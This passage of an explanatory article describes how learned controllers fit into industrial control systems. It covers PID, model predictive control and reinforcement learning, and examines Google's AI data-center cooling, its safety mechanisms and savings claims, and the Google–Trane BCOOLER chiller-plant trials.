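# Machine-learning controllers in industrial plants, power grids and data-center cooling

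## How a physical plant is controlled and where a learned controller fits

A machine-learning controller is a control system that learns its decision rules, or the models it uses to make decisions, from data or from trial and error. Companies have used these controllers to help cool data centers, run chemical plants and refineries, and operate power grids. A learned controller usually joins an existing control system that still handles most of the control, and the harm a mistake can do depends a good deal on where the learned controller sits in that system.

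Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, defines control for students as the active use of a process's inputs to counteract disturbances, so that its outputs stay close to their desired values. In a steam-heated tank, for example, cold water flows in, steam passing through a coil heats it, and warm water flows out. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Equipment Specifications* describe a well-mixed tank of this kind that engineering students practise on, with control valves on the water and steam lines, and suggest adding ice to see what happens. The water temperature is the output, the opening of the steam valve is the input, and the ice is a disturbance.

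### The feedback loop

A control loop has a sensor, a controller and an actuator, according to the 2023 guide to operational technology (the computers and devices that run physical equipment) from NIST, the US standards institute. In the tank, a thermometer measures the water temperature. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint, or target, say 60 °C, and calculates a new valve position. The actuator moves the valve, the temperature changes, and the thermometer measures it again. This is called feedback because the controller uses the result of each action to choose the next one.

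Most loops use a PID controller, named for the proportional, integral and derivative terms that it adds together:

valve opening = K<sub>p</sub> × error + K<sub>i</sub> × (error accumulated over time) + K<sub>d</sub> × (rate of change of error)

The error is the setpoint minus the measured temperature, and the three K's are tuning constants that an engineer chooses. A simplified tank shows why one term is not enough. Suppose the water enters at 10 °C and each percentage point of valve opening eventually adds 1 °C, so holding a setpoint of 60 °C requires the valve to be 50% open. With the proportional term alone and K<sub>p</sub> set to 4, the tank settles at 50 °C, because the 10-degree error opens the valve 40%, just enough to hold that temperature. The integral term removes this offset by opening the valve further while any error remains. The derivative term responds to how fast the error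 is changing and reduces the steam when the tank is warming quickly.

Engineers arrived at the three terms in roughly that order. The first automatic controllers switched on and off, according to Skogestad, and made the process oscillate. Proportional controllers followed in the 1920s, with operators correcting the offset by hand, and in 1939 the Taylor Instrument Company brought out the first general-purpose controller with all three terms. The design is still widely used. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016) puts the number of PID loops in the world at about 5 billion. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) repeats an older estimate that over 95% of process-control loops are PID.

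PID controllers are appealing partly because they need no model of the tank. They react to the error, whatever caused it, but only after the water has cooled. Engineers can add feedforward control, which measures a disturbance such as colder inlet water and adjusts the steam before the tank temperature changes, but this requires some knowledge of how the tank responds.

### From one loop to a whole plant

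One loop can also set the target for another. In a common arrangement, the temperature controller sets a target for steam flow, and a second, faster loop moves the steam valve to deliver that flow. If the steam pressure drops, the faster loop corrects the flow before the water has time to cool.

A large plant contains many such loops. They run on a distributed control system, a network of computers that also handles the alarms and the operators' screens. A supervisory computer sends setpoints to local controllers around the site and collects their measurements. NIST notes that dividing the work this way reduces the effect of a single fault on the whole system.

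The layers go from fast to slow. The bottom layer is the equipment, such as valves, pumps and sensors. The basic loops above it hold temperatures, flows and levels at their setpoints, with cycle times as short as milliseconds. Supervisory control chooses those setpoints, such as whether a tank should be at 60 °C or 58 °C, based on what the next unit needs and what steam costs. Planning, the top layer, determines how much the plant should make this week and from which raw materials. Skogestad explains the layering by the tasks' different time scales, which let engineers solve them separately with little loss.

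An operator can take the place of software in the supervisory layer, and manual control is still common, according to *Supervisory control*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. A learned supervisory controller may therefore replace an algorithm at one site and a person's habits at another, and a claimed saving means something different in each case.

Where software does choose the setpoints, the established advanced method is model predictive control. Every minute or so, the controller takes the latest measurements and uses a model of the process to predict the next half hour under many possible sequences of moves. It picks the sequence with the lowest cost, carries out the first move, then measures again and replans. For the tank, with T the temperature and v the valve opening at each future step, a typical cost is

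J = Σ [ q (T − T<sub>setpoint</sub>)² + r (change in v)² ]

where the weights q and r trade accuracy against wear and abrupt movement. The search also respects limits, for instance that the valve cannot open beyond 100%. The advantage over separate PID loops grows when several variables interact, as when a change in water flow disturbs both the level and the temperature.

Refineries and petrochemical plants had widely adopted model predictive control by the end of the 1980s. It spread more slowly elsewhere than academics expected. Skogestad, who is openly critical of the enthusiasm for it, points to the cost of obtaining and maintaining the model. In a survey presented by the International Federation of Automatic Control, IFAC (2018), 91% of respondents rated the current impact of PID control as high, compared with 62% for model predictive control. For future impact, the figures were 78%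 for PID control and 85% for model predictive control.

Craig, Aldrich and colleagues (2011), in *Control in the Process Industries*, describe the main benefit of PID control as technical, and write that a significant economic gain usually requires advanced control that optimizes the setpoints of the PID loops. They report one major vendor's figures of 3–5% more throughput and 3–5% less fuel from such advanced control. Although the figures come from a vendor, they are a useful baseline for judging learned controllers. A learned controller that saves 4% compared with manual operation may be doing no better than conventional software could.

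Conventional and learned controllers also overlap. Engineers have long fitted the simple models inside model predictive control to data from plant tests. More recently, they have also used flexible models such as neural networks, which can capture more complicated behavior but are harder to inspect, and decision rules that come from training instead of an engineer's design.

### Four degrees of authority

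A learned component can sit at several points in this structure, and its authority over the process grows from one to the next.

A learned model has the least authority when it only forecasts an input, such as the temperature of the incoming water over the next hour, for a conventional controller or a person to use. If the forecast is 5 degrees too low, feedforward control in the simplified tank adds five percentage points too much steam, and the feedback loop then removes the excess.

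In advisory mode, a component has somewhat more authority. It recommends a change, such as lowering the setpoint to 58 °C, and the operator decides whether to make it. A bad recommendation has no effect unless the operator accepts it, but an operator who has accepted a hundred good ones may not check the next one carefully.

The third degree is choosing setpoints. The software writes 58 °C into the temperature controller, and the PID loop below adjusts the steam to reach it. The loop will correct for ice in the tank, but it will not protect against a wrong setpoint. If the software writes 85 °C instead of 58 °C, the loop will heat the water to 85 °C, because it corrects only the difference between the measured temperature and the setpoint.

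At the fourth degree, the learned controller replaces the PID controller and moves the valve directly. It may act every few seconds, with no lower loop to compensate for a poor decision.

The last two usually mean operation in closed loop. NIST and most control engineers call any system with feedback a closed loop, but in accounts of learned controllers the term generally means that the controller's outputs reach the process without a person approving each one.

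Some designs fall between the degrees. Reinforcement learning, the training method described below, often adds to a PID controller instead of replacing it. Gu (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a learning algorithm to find good operating parameters in a simulated industrial process, which an ordinary tuned PID controller then applied. A forecast can also have more authority than it seems to. If an automatic optimizer uses the forecast to set the plant and nobody checks, the forecast in effect determines the setpoints.

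### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning trains a decision rule by rewarding the results of its actions. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, explain its parts with a process much like the tank. The state is the condition of the process at a given moment, here the water temperature, the inlet temperature, the flow and the steam pressure. The action is whatever the controller can change, such as a valve or a setpoint. After each action the process moves to a new state, partly by chance; in their example, high coolant flow lowers the temperature with 90% probability and leaves it unchanged with 10%. The reward is a number that scores each step. The policy is the rule that assigns an action to every state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total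 reward:

maximize E[ r<sub>0</sub> + γr<sub>1</sub> + γ²r<sub>2</sub> + … ]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The controller has to take these into account because steam that enters the coil now warms the water later, so an action that looks good for one minute can make the temperature overshoot in the next ten.

Many algorithms estimate action values. An action value is the total reward expected from taking a given action in a given state and then following the current policy. The algorithm improves these estimates from experience, shifts the policy toward the actions with the highest estimates, then repeats both steps.

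What a controller learns to do depends on its reward. Suppose an engineer wants to keep the tank near 60 °C and save steam, and sets the reward at each step to minus the valve opening in percent, minus w times the squared temperature error. With w = 10, the best steady temperature in the simplified tank is 59.95 °C. With w = 0.1, it is 55 °C, since the steam saved outweighs the penalty for the temperature error. Because an algorithm that works correctly can still produce the second result, engineers often state the important requirements as separate constraints, for example that the temperature must stay below a limit with high probability, and use the reward for cost.

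Real problems are larger but have the same form. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes cooling plants where the state was 50 sensor readings, the action was a set of 12 setpoints and on-off choices, and the reward was the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step. Reinforcement learning appealed to the researchers partly because, unlike model predictive control, it did not require a detailed physical model of every building. The controller has to learn from experience instead, and that experience can come from three sources.

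A simulator is the safest place to train a policy. The policy can repeatedly boil a simulated tank dry without damaging real equipment. The simulator's weakness is any difference between it and the plant, so careful builders try to model the plant closely. In *A continuous stirred tank heater simulation model with applications*, Thornhill, Patwardhan and Shah modelled a real heated tank at the University of Alberta and measured its irregularities, including the volume that the heating coils take up.

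Past records come from the real plant, but they cover only what people and earlier controllers did. If operators have always kept the tank between 58 and 62 °C, the records contain no data for 70 °C, so a model's estimate for that temperature is a guess.

Training data from the live plant are the most realistic but the hardest to collect. The controller has to try actions with uncertain results on equipment that is in production, and the data build up slowly. Luo and colleagues got around 10,000 examples from a month of operation. Developers therefore often combine data sources. Bloor and colleagues describe a two-stage method for bioprocesses in which the policy trains at length on an approximate model and then continues learning on the real process.

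### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it now operates in. In the tank, limescale could cause it. Suppose a learned controller was trained on records from a clean coil, where a 50% valve opening warms the water from 10 to 60 °C. A year later, scale on the coil has cut the heat delivered at any given opening by a fifth. The controller still opens the valve to 50%, and the water now reaches only 50 °C. If the controller also reads the tank temperature, it may add steam, but its training data included no case where the water stayed below 60 °C with the valve half open, so its response is hard to predict. A PID controller would keep opening the valve until it reached 62.5% and the water was back at 60 °C.

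A model predictive controller with an outdated model has the same problem. How the problem appears depends on how much authority the learned part has. If the learned part only chose the setpoint, the PID loop would mask the effect of the scale, while the learned estimate of how much steam each setpoint requires became steadily less accurate.

A plant has several defences between an error like this and an accident. Suppose a learned controller keeps adding steam when it should not. Software limits first reject or trim any command outside a permitted range. If the water still heats up, an alarm sounds in the control room at, say, 80 °C, and the operator can close the valve by hand or switch to the conventional fallback controller. At 90 °C the safety instrumented system cuts off the steam. This system has its own sensor, logic and shutoff valve, and is often independent of the ordinary controls.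 If pressure still builds up in a closed tank, a relief valve opens mechanically, without a computer.

### Why the label "AI" is a poor guide

How much authority a system has over the plant is a better guide to its risk than whether its seller calls it AI, partly because official definitions of AI are broad. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with other US agencies and partners from six other countries, counts as AI any system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. It includes ladder logic, the simple switching rules that have run factory equipment for decades, and a class of safety instrumented systems. By that definition, the fixed rule that cuts the steam at 90 °C and a neural network that forecasts tomorrow's water temperature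 are both AI, even though the rule can stop the plant and the network has no control over it.

The guidance distinguishes passive systems, which make recommendations, from active systems, which directly influence control. It urges caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Most of its plant-floor examples involve detecting faults, predicting maintenance needs and supporting operators, tasks that give the system little authority.

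How a rule was made also matters, mainly because it affects how likely a mistake is and how hard it is to foresee. An engineer can read a fixed shutdown rule and test it completely, but cannot do the same with a large neural network. CISA concentrates on machine learning because it raises more complex safety and security questions. How far a mistake goes, and how fast, depends on what the system can change and within what limits. A learned controller that may move the tank's setpoint only between 58 and 62 °C can waste steam or spoil some product. With a permitted range of 20 to 95 °C, the same software could heat the tank past its alarm and as far as its emergency shutdown.

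## Google's data-center cooling: from advice to direct control

Google's machine-learning system first recommended cooling settings to operators, then began controlling the cooling directly about two years later. Nearly all the evidence about both stages comes from Google. The company explained its safeguards in some detail but published much less about how it measured the energy savings.

Servers turn the electricity they use into heat. In a large data center, chilled water carries that heat out of the server halls, and cooling towers release it to the outside air, mostly by evaporation. When the air is too warm for the towers alone, chillers (large refrigeration machines) do the rest and use much more electricity. Operators or control software must decide how many chillers, towers, pumps and fans to run, and how hard. The cheapest combination changes with the weather and the load on the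 servers.

Google tracks the result with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.12, the building uses 12 units of energy for cooling, electrical losses and other overhead for every 100 units that reach the computers.

### The system that advised operators

Jim Gao, an engineer on Google's data-center team, started the work in the time that Google let staff spend outside their official jobs, according to Kava in Google's announcement, *Better data centers through machine learning*. In *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, Gao (2014) trained a neural network on operating records to predict PUE, with an average error of 0.004, or about 0.4% at a PUE of 1.1. Engineers can use a model like this to compare settings before they try them on the plant, but it does not control the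 plant itself.

Researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then helped turn the predictor into a system that recommended settings. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how they trained a group of neural networks to predict average future PUE, using past readings from thousands of sensors, including temperatures, pump speeds and setpoints. Two more groups of networks predicted the data center's temperature and pressure over the next hour. The team used these predictions to test each recommendation in simulation, so that they could reject a setting that saved energy but pushed the temperature too high.

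One lesson operators took from the advice was to spread the cooling load over more machines. This can save energy partly because the power used by fans and pumps rises roughly with the cube of their speed. In the ideal case, two fans at half speed move as much air as one at full speed for a quarter of the power. Gao also told Trellis, in *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, that the system had suggested reducing the flow of cooling water where the conventional approach was to increase it.

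*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators told the developers the recommendations took too much effort and supervision to carry out, and asked whether the software could achieve similar savings without that work.

### Control every five minutes

Every five minutes, the 2018 system's cloud software collected a snapshot from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that met its safety constraints, and sent it to the data center. The local control system checked the commands and carried them out.

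Gamble and Gao call this direct control but do not list the actions. The commands passed through the site's own control system, so the arrangement looks more like supervisory control than a neural network moving valves by itself.

### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms for keeping the system within safe bounds. They explain some at length and others in a single line, so readers have to partly infer which failure each one addresses.

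Uncertainty estimation deals with gaps in the training data. The software calculates a confidence level for each of billions of possible actions and discards those with low confidence. If a plant has never run six cooling towers with one pump, a forecast that this combination would save 20% deserves little trust. Gamble and Gao do not explain how the confidence is calculated. In a related system, Luo and colleagues estimated uncertainty from the disagreement among several networks. This method would give no warning if all the networks had learned the same error from a faulty sensor.

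Any remaining action then goes through two-layer verification. The cloud software checks it against a list of safety constraints that the operators defined, and the local control system checks it against its own constraints. The second check can stop a bad command caused by a fault in the cloud software or in transmission, and it leaves the people on site in charge of the limits. Neither check can catch a poor choice within the limits.

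An action can pass both checks and still turn out badly, for example if a pump fails a minute later. Google therefore monitors the system continuously for violations of the safety constraints. If one occurs, the controls automatically switch to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state. The transfer is meant to be smooth because an abrupt change could upset temperatures and water pressures across the plant, for example if the learned controller has been running three chillers at low power and the conventional rules call for one at full power.

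Because the learned part runs in the cloud, the plant depends on a network link, and constant communication between the cloud and the plant is a separate item on the list. Presumably this keeps the software from acting on old readings and exposes a broken connection quickly, but Gamble and Gao do not say how long an interruption the system tolerates. When AI control ends for any reason, the site returns to the rules and heuristics that ordinary cooling plants use. These may waste energy, but they do not need the neural networks' forecasts or the cloud.

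Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands take precedence, so they can step in when something fails in a way nobody anticipated. To use this override well, they have to recognize the system's mistakes, but good decisions can look like mistakes. *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (Structured Cabling News, 2018) reports that during a tornado watch at a site in the Midwest, the system changed the plant's settings in a way the operators found counterintuitive. When they looked more closely, they found that the change was right for saving energy in those conditions. An operator with less time or less trust in the software might have reversed it.

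Gamble and Gao describe the system as operating safely and dependably. They do not report how often the checks rejected an action, the system failed over or operators took control, so an outsider cannot tell whether the mechanisms stopped many errors or had few to stop. They also do not mention separate sensors for the monitoring. If the learned controller, both checks and the monitor relied on the same thermometer, and it read three degrees low, they could all fail to detect that the hall was three degrees too warm.

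### A deliberately narrow operating range

Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used. Gamble and Gao write that they did this to put safety and reliability first, and they acknowledge a trade-off with energy savings.

Suppose a plant could safely supply water at anything from 10 to 20 °C, but its operators have usually kept it between 14 and 16 °C. Limiting the learned controller to 13–17 °C keeps it close to conditions in the training records, where its forecasts are most reliable, and leaves the servers some margin if a forecast is wrong. It also rules out 19 °C water on a mild day, which might use the least energy. Some of the system's savings came from unusual settings. Dan Fuenffinger, one of Google's operators, said it learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling inside the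 data center.

Google published neither the limits nor an estimate of how much they reduced the savings. It planned to widen the limits as the technology matured. The 40% saving it reported in 2016 and the 30% saving it reported in 2018 measure different things, so subtracting one from the other does not give that reduction.

### What the savings figures measure

The table compares Google's figures with those from later trials that Google ran with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, at two commercial sites.

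| Reported saving | Quantity measured | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% (Evans and Gao) | Energy used for cooling | The same data center with recommendations switched off |
| 15% (Evans and Gao) | All overhead energy counted in PUE | The same |
| 12%, rising to about 30% (Gamble and Gao) | Energy per ton of cooling | Historical performance before AI control |
| About 9% and 13% (Luo and colleagues) | Energy used by the chiller plant | Trane's rule-based controller, on alternating days |

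The first two rows describe the same result. Google's numbers imply that cooling made up about three-eighths of the overhead at the test site, so a 40% cut in cooling energy was a 15% cut in overhead. At a PUE of 1.12, Google's average at the time, that would bring the PUE down to about 1.10 and reduce the building's total energy use by 1.6%, which is still a lot of electricity at Google's scale.

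Evans and Gao write that the system cut cooling energy by "up to" 40%, which is a maximum, but also that it did so "consistently". Their published evidence is a graph of one typical day of testing at one data center. PUE fell sharply when the team switched the recommendations on and jumped back when they switched them off. The weather is unlikely to have changed at exactly those moments, so the graph is good evidence that the recommendations had an effect, but much weaker evidence of how much energy they would save over a year. Evans and Gao do not say how long the test lasted or whether they corrected for weather and server load.

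The 2018 figure covers a longer period but has a less clearly defined baseline. Gamble and Gao compared the energy used per ton of cooling (a heat-removal rate of about 3.5 kW) with past performance. They do not say which months or sites made up the baseline, or whether it included the period when operators were already following the 2016 system's advice. If it did, the 30% saving came on top of the earlier savings; otherwise, it may include them.

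Gamble and Gao attribute the rise from 12% to about 30% over nine months to the growth in training data from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The two lines on their graph move together, but the percentage would also track anything else that improved steadily over those months, such as the operators' experience with the system. They also plotted a trailing twelve-month figure, which evens out the seasons. Taken literally, this means the first point, at the launch of autonomous control, mostly reflects the year before the launch, so part of the later gain could come from those older months dropping out of the average. The count of examples is also hard to interpret. One snapshot every five minutes gives about 105,000 a year at one site, so Google must have counted them in some other way.

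Evans and Gao had promised to explain their method in an upcoming publication. Two years later, Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and Deepmind Take 2* (2018) observed that much of Google's data remained unpublished. When Luo and colleagues referred to the data-center algorithm in 2022, they cited the 2018 blog post.

The savings figures have become less precise as they have been repeated. Talib (2025), in *The intelligent loop*, an analysis for the data-center advisory organization Uptime Institute, gives Google's saving as "up to 30%", although Gamble and Gao had reported around 30% on average. In Google's podcast *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, a distinguished engineer at the company recalled savings of between 15% and 40%. The same two percentages appeared in 2016 as two ways of expressing a single saving, so they may not be a range.

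Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (August 2026) warns that reported savings from AI cooling are "not always directly comparable" and may be a poor guide to what operators can achieve at their own facilities. It names Google's 2016 result as the industry's best-known benchmark. Other operators mainly lack information about how well Google's plant ran before AI control. A site with poorly tuned controls might save more than Google did, though conventional retuning might achieve some of that saving.

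### Whether the system uses reinforcement learning

Electronics Cooling called the algorithm reinforcement learning in 2018, and the label is common, but neither of Google's two announcements uses it. They describe neural networks that predict the effects of possible actions and software that picks the best one. That description would also fit model predictive control with a learned model.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, declines to count Google's data-center cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that the controller was not a form of predictive control. The best evidence against this caution is a paper by Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind. They call the core of their own reinforcement-learning algorithm "similar" to the one that controls cooling in Google's data centers. Rawat discusses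 their paper at length and describes it as building on earlier reinforcement learning at Google's data centers, which seems inconsistent with declining to count that work.

The two labels are closer in meaning than the dispute suggests. Suppose a network learns from a year of records to forecast the energy used in the hour after each action. The existing controller made every later decision in that hour, so the forecast is an action value for that controller's policy. Choosing the action with the lowest forecast improves on the policy, and retraining on the results starts the next round of improvement. Luo and colleagues describe their method in these terms, but another engineer could call the same software a forecast followed by a search.

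Their statement makes reinforcement learning the more likely description, but "similar" is not the confirmation Rawat asks for. For safety, it matters more whether the system ever tried actions it was unsure about in order to learn from them, as reinforcement learning often does. Google's practice of discarding low-confidence actions suggests that the system did not, but Gamble and Gao do not address this.

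### How widely the system runs

In 2018 Gao told Trellis that the system was live in "multiple Google data centers" and that Google planned to extend it to more. Since 2022 Google has confirmed that it still uses the system, but it appears not to have said more precisely how widely.

Peter Pellerzi, the engineer in Google's podcast, said shortly after Chile's nationwide blackout in February 2025 that Google had used machine learning to run its cooling plants for several years. He described software that adjusts the plant for the weather expected two hours later. The software turns down a chiller, which puzzles anyone watching, and then speeds up the fans and pumps a little to provide the same cooling with less power. Pellerzi, who works on construction and said he was not an expert on the AI, did not say how many sites use the software.

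Google's average PUE is inconclusive. It stayed around 1.12 from 2016 to 2018. If every site had cut its overhead by 15% in that time, the average should have fallen to about 1.10, so the flat figure is consistent with a system that ran at only some sites. Google's web page *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives an average of 1.09 for 2025, compared with 1.54 in an industry survey. The page does not mention AI control of cooling, and newer buildings and equipment could account for the improvement.

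## The Google and Trane trials on two chiller plants

DeepMind, Google and Trane tested a learned controller on two working chiller plants for three months each, then published how it worked and much of what went wrong. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus. The other served a commercial building with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Luo and colleagues adapted the controller, BCOOLER, from the data-center system that Gamble and Gao described. These plants were harder to control than data-center cooling because the need for cooling changed as people came and went, and there were more machines to coordinate.

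### What the controller could change

A chiller plant for a building works much like a data center's cooling system. Cold water flows through coils that cool the indoor air. A chiller moves the heat from that water into a second loop of water, called condenser water, which carries it to a cooling tower. On cold days some plants can leave the chillers' compressors off, which engineers call free cooling.

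Running the cooling tower fans harder uses more electricity, but it makes the condenser water colder, so the chiller needs less. Trane's conventional controller sets this balance with programmed rules. In the trials, it was both the comparison and the fallback controller.

BCOOLER was a supervisory controller running in closed loop. Every five minutes, it used its 50 measurements to choose 12 values. The table gives the permitted ranges for these values at one of the sites.

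| Value | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Chilled-water temperature (a separate setpoint for each of three chillers) | 40–52 °F |
| Number of chillers running with compressors | 0–3 |
| Number of chillers in free cooling | 0–3 |
| Chilled-water temperature in free cooling | 42–52 °F |
| Number of cooling towers | 1–3 |
| Cooling-tower water temperature | 40–100 °F |
| Condenser-water flow | 700–5,400 gallons per minute |
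| Number of condenser-water pumps | 1–3 |
| Number of chilled-water pumps | 1–3 |
| Pressure difference driving the chilled water | 12.5–20 psi |

Trane, the building managers and the developers drew up 59 constraints on the actions and 24 on the plant's measurements. A constraint on an action might cap one chiller's setpoint at 42 °F. Software can enforce this with certainty, because it can check the setpoint before sending it. A constraint on a measurement might require the water leaving the plant to stay at or below 45 °F. To meet this constraint, the software has to predict what the plant will do next, and a change in the weather can make that prediction wrong.

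### How BCOOLER chose an action

The predictions came from ten neural networks of the same design. Each started from different random weights and received the training data in a different order. Each network took in 62 numbers, the 50 measurements and the 12 values of a possible action, and produced 25 forecasts for the next 15 minutes. One was the plant's average power use. The other 24 were the highest or lowest level that each constrained measurement would reach, because crossing a limit even briefly violates it.

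The networks learned from the plant's records. For every past five-minute step, the records contain the measurements, the action and what happened over the next 15 minutes, so training meant fitting the forecasts to known results. The developers retrained all ten networks every day with the newest data, which included the results of BCOOLER's actions.

BCOOLER used the forecasts to compare possible actions. Each action consisted of 12 values, and even with only four options for each continuous value, there were about 10 million combinations. That was too many to score when a decision had to follow within a minute of new readings. The software therefore built the combinations one value at a time and dropped those that already broke a constraint on actions. About 100,000 candidates remained at each step. Most were close to the previous action, for fine adjustment, and a few were further away.

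The next step removed candidates that might break a constraint on a measurement. For an upper limit, the rule was to keep an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten networks' forecasts, σ is their standard deviation (a measure of how much they disagree), u is the limit, and α sets how cautious the controller is.

Suppose the water temperature limit is 45 °F and α is 2. For one action, the networks forecast 44.0 °F with a standard deviation of 0.3. The rule gives 44.0 + 2 × 0.3 = 44.6, so the software accepts the action. For another action, they forecast 43.8 °F with a standard deviation of 0.8. The rule gives 45.4, so the software rejects it even though its forecast is cooler. If forecast errors were normally distributed with these standard deviations, the rejected action would have about a 1 in 15 chance of exceeding 45 °F, and the accepted one would have less than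 a 1 in 2,000 chance.

Luo and colleagues set α to 1 in the trials, a value that would allow both of these actions. They do not explain the choice. A larger α would have blocked more violations but also more of the unfamiliar actions that might save energy. The rule also lacks the formal guarantees of some other filters, because the networks can all make the same wrong forecast.

BCOOLER usually chose the surviving action with the lowest forecast power use, after adding a penalty for disagreement. It explored in 5% of steps, or about 14 times on each day it ran the plant. In those steps, it turned the penalty into a bonus and drew an action at random, favoring those with low or uncertain forecasts. Suppose one action has a forecast of 500 ± 10 kW and another 495 ± 30 kW, and α, the weight on disagreement, is 1. Normally, BCOOLER scores them 510 and 525 and picks the first. When exploring,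 it scores them 490 and 465 and favors the second, because the plant might use much less power than the average forecast.

The exploratory actions had to pass the same filter as all the others. The controller could therefore favor an action because its energy use was uncertain, but uncertainty about whether the action would break a limit could only count against it. This is a sensible way to experiment in an occupied building, because a bad guess should usually waste electricity rather than make people uncomfortable.

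Trane's building management system could check and alter each command before passing it to the equipment. The plant returned to conventional control automatically if a measurement went too far past its limit or if BCOOLER found no permitted action. The developers and Trane could switch BCOOLER off if its choices worried them, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand.

### Savings of 9% and 13%

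The two controllers ran each plant on alternating days, and the developers discarded the first two hours after each handover so that water chilled by one controller would not affect the other's results. They grouped the remaining hours by outside temperature and cooling load and compared the controllers only within each group. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to conditions that lasted longer. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

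This design is better than most in the field. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 peer-reviewed papers on trials in real buildings and judges that 71% used methods that may give unreliable estimates of savings. Some trials compared the new controller with a simulation of the old one, controlled only a few rooms, or lasted less than a week. The commercial trials with none of these faults saved 15% of energy on average, with longer trials counting for more. The Google and Trane trials also had none of these faults, and their results are close to that average, which makes them easier to believe.

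Testing a controller in only a few rooms can exaggerate its savings because heat moves through walls. In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) simulated a building in Indiana with advanced control in one of its two zones. That zone's heating cost fell by 18%, or $1.83 over five days. But it drew heat from the other zone, whose cost rose by $1.21, so the building saved only $0.62.

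A chiller plant serves all its buildings at once, so the trials avoided this problem, though a smaller version of it may remain. If the plant sends warmer water, the fans that blow air over the coils may have to work harder. These fans are outside the plant, and Luo and colleagues counted only the plant's energy, so their results would not include any extra fan power.

Savings could be higher at an average plant, because Trane tuned its own rules while preparing the sites, which gave BCOOLER a stronger baseline to beat. But BCOOLER saved less on hot, busy days than in cool weather and at low load, because machines running close to capacity leave the controller few choices. The trials took place between seasons, and the published results by weather cover July 19 to November 1, 2021. Luo and colleagues take the variety of weather as a sign that the savings would hold all year, but a site with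 long, hot summers would probably save less.

Luo and colleagues do not say whether they averaged percentages or kilowatts, and the choice may also affect the reported saving. Suppose a plant spends half its hours in mild weather using 200 kW, of which the learned controller saves 15%, and half in hot weather using 600 kW, of which it saves 5%. The average of the two percentages is 10%, but the plant's energy use falls by only 7.5%.

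They also give no margin of error, and neither do 91% of the papers in the review by Khabbazi and colleagues. Each controller ran each plant for only about 45 days, and BCOOLER changed during that time as the developers retrained it and fixed its software. Its savings rose during the trial. More data, better software and cooler autumn weather could each explain the rise, and the trial's results don't distinguish between them.

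Luo and colleagues also report that BCOOLER stayed within the 24 constraints on measurements at one site most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. Both controllers broke some of the limits, partly because people had set them too tight. The comparison is reassuring, since occupants were no worse off on BCOOLER's days, but it is less informative about rare failures. Luo and colleagues do not say how often the plant had to return to conventional control.

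### Networks that ignored the actions

The project began with less than a year of records from the conventional controller, which followed fixed rules and so barely changed many of its settings. The early networks relied on the weather and the load alone, which were enough to forecast power use well. When the developers changed only the action, the forecast often stayed the same.

Such a network can have a low average error and still be useless for control. If it forecasts 400 kW with one chiller and 400 kW with two, it gives no reason to prefer either. It could also be unsafe, because a network that forecasts 44 °F water whatever the setpoint would make a setpoint of 52 °F look safe. If all ten networks ignored the setpoint, their forecasts would agree, so the filter would treat the forecast as reliable.

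The developers found the fault with unit tests, which programmers normally use to check that a small piece of code gives a known answer. Each test took a real moment from the records, changed one value of the action and compared the change in the forecast with the change engineers expected. In the records, for example, two chillers used more power than one in similar weather at a load of around 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. A good network had to reproduce both results. Another test moved a chiller's setpoint half a degree up and down from 42 °F.

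The team worked out a few dozen such relationships from engineering knowledge and the records, automatically generated many tests from them, and combined the results into one score. It then relied mainly on that score to decide whether to deploy a new model.

To fix the networks, the developers cut the measurements from 176 to 50, which left fewer ways to forecast without using the action. They also divided each network into parts that received only the inputs relevant to their forecasts. A forecast of water flow, for instance, may need only the flow setpoint and a few readings from near the pump. These changes sometimes increased the average error, but the developers accepted that because the networks then responded correctly to the actions.

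The networks still failed to learn some relationships, such as how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, even though the pumps use a lot of power. The developers then discarded the conventional controller's records, about ten times as many as BCOOLER's own, and trained only on data from the days when BCOOLER controlled the plant. They suspected that under the conventional controller's fixed rules, the number of pumps had always changed together with other settings, so the networks could not separate their effects.

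The drawback of this remedy is that the useful data exist only after the learned controller has run the plant. Most projects avoid this problem by first training the controller in a simulator, as did all the reinforcement-learning trials that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed. The Google and Trane team, however, had no accurate simulator of either plant.

The unit tests cover only what engineers already know. They can catch a network that has missed an obvious fact about chillers, but they cannot confirm that an untried strategy works. If the engineers' expectation is wrong, a network with the same mistake is more likely to pass.

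### Constraints that were hard to write down

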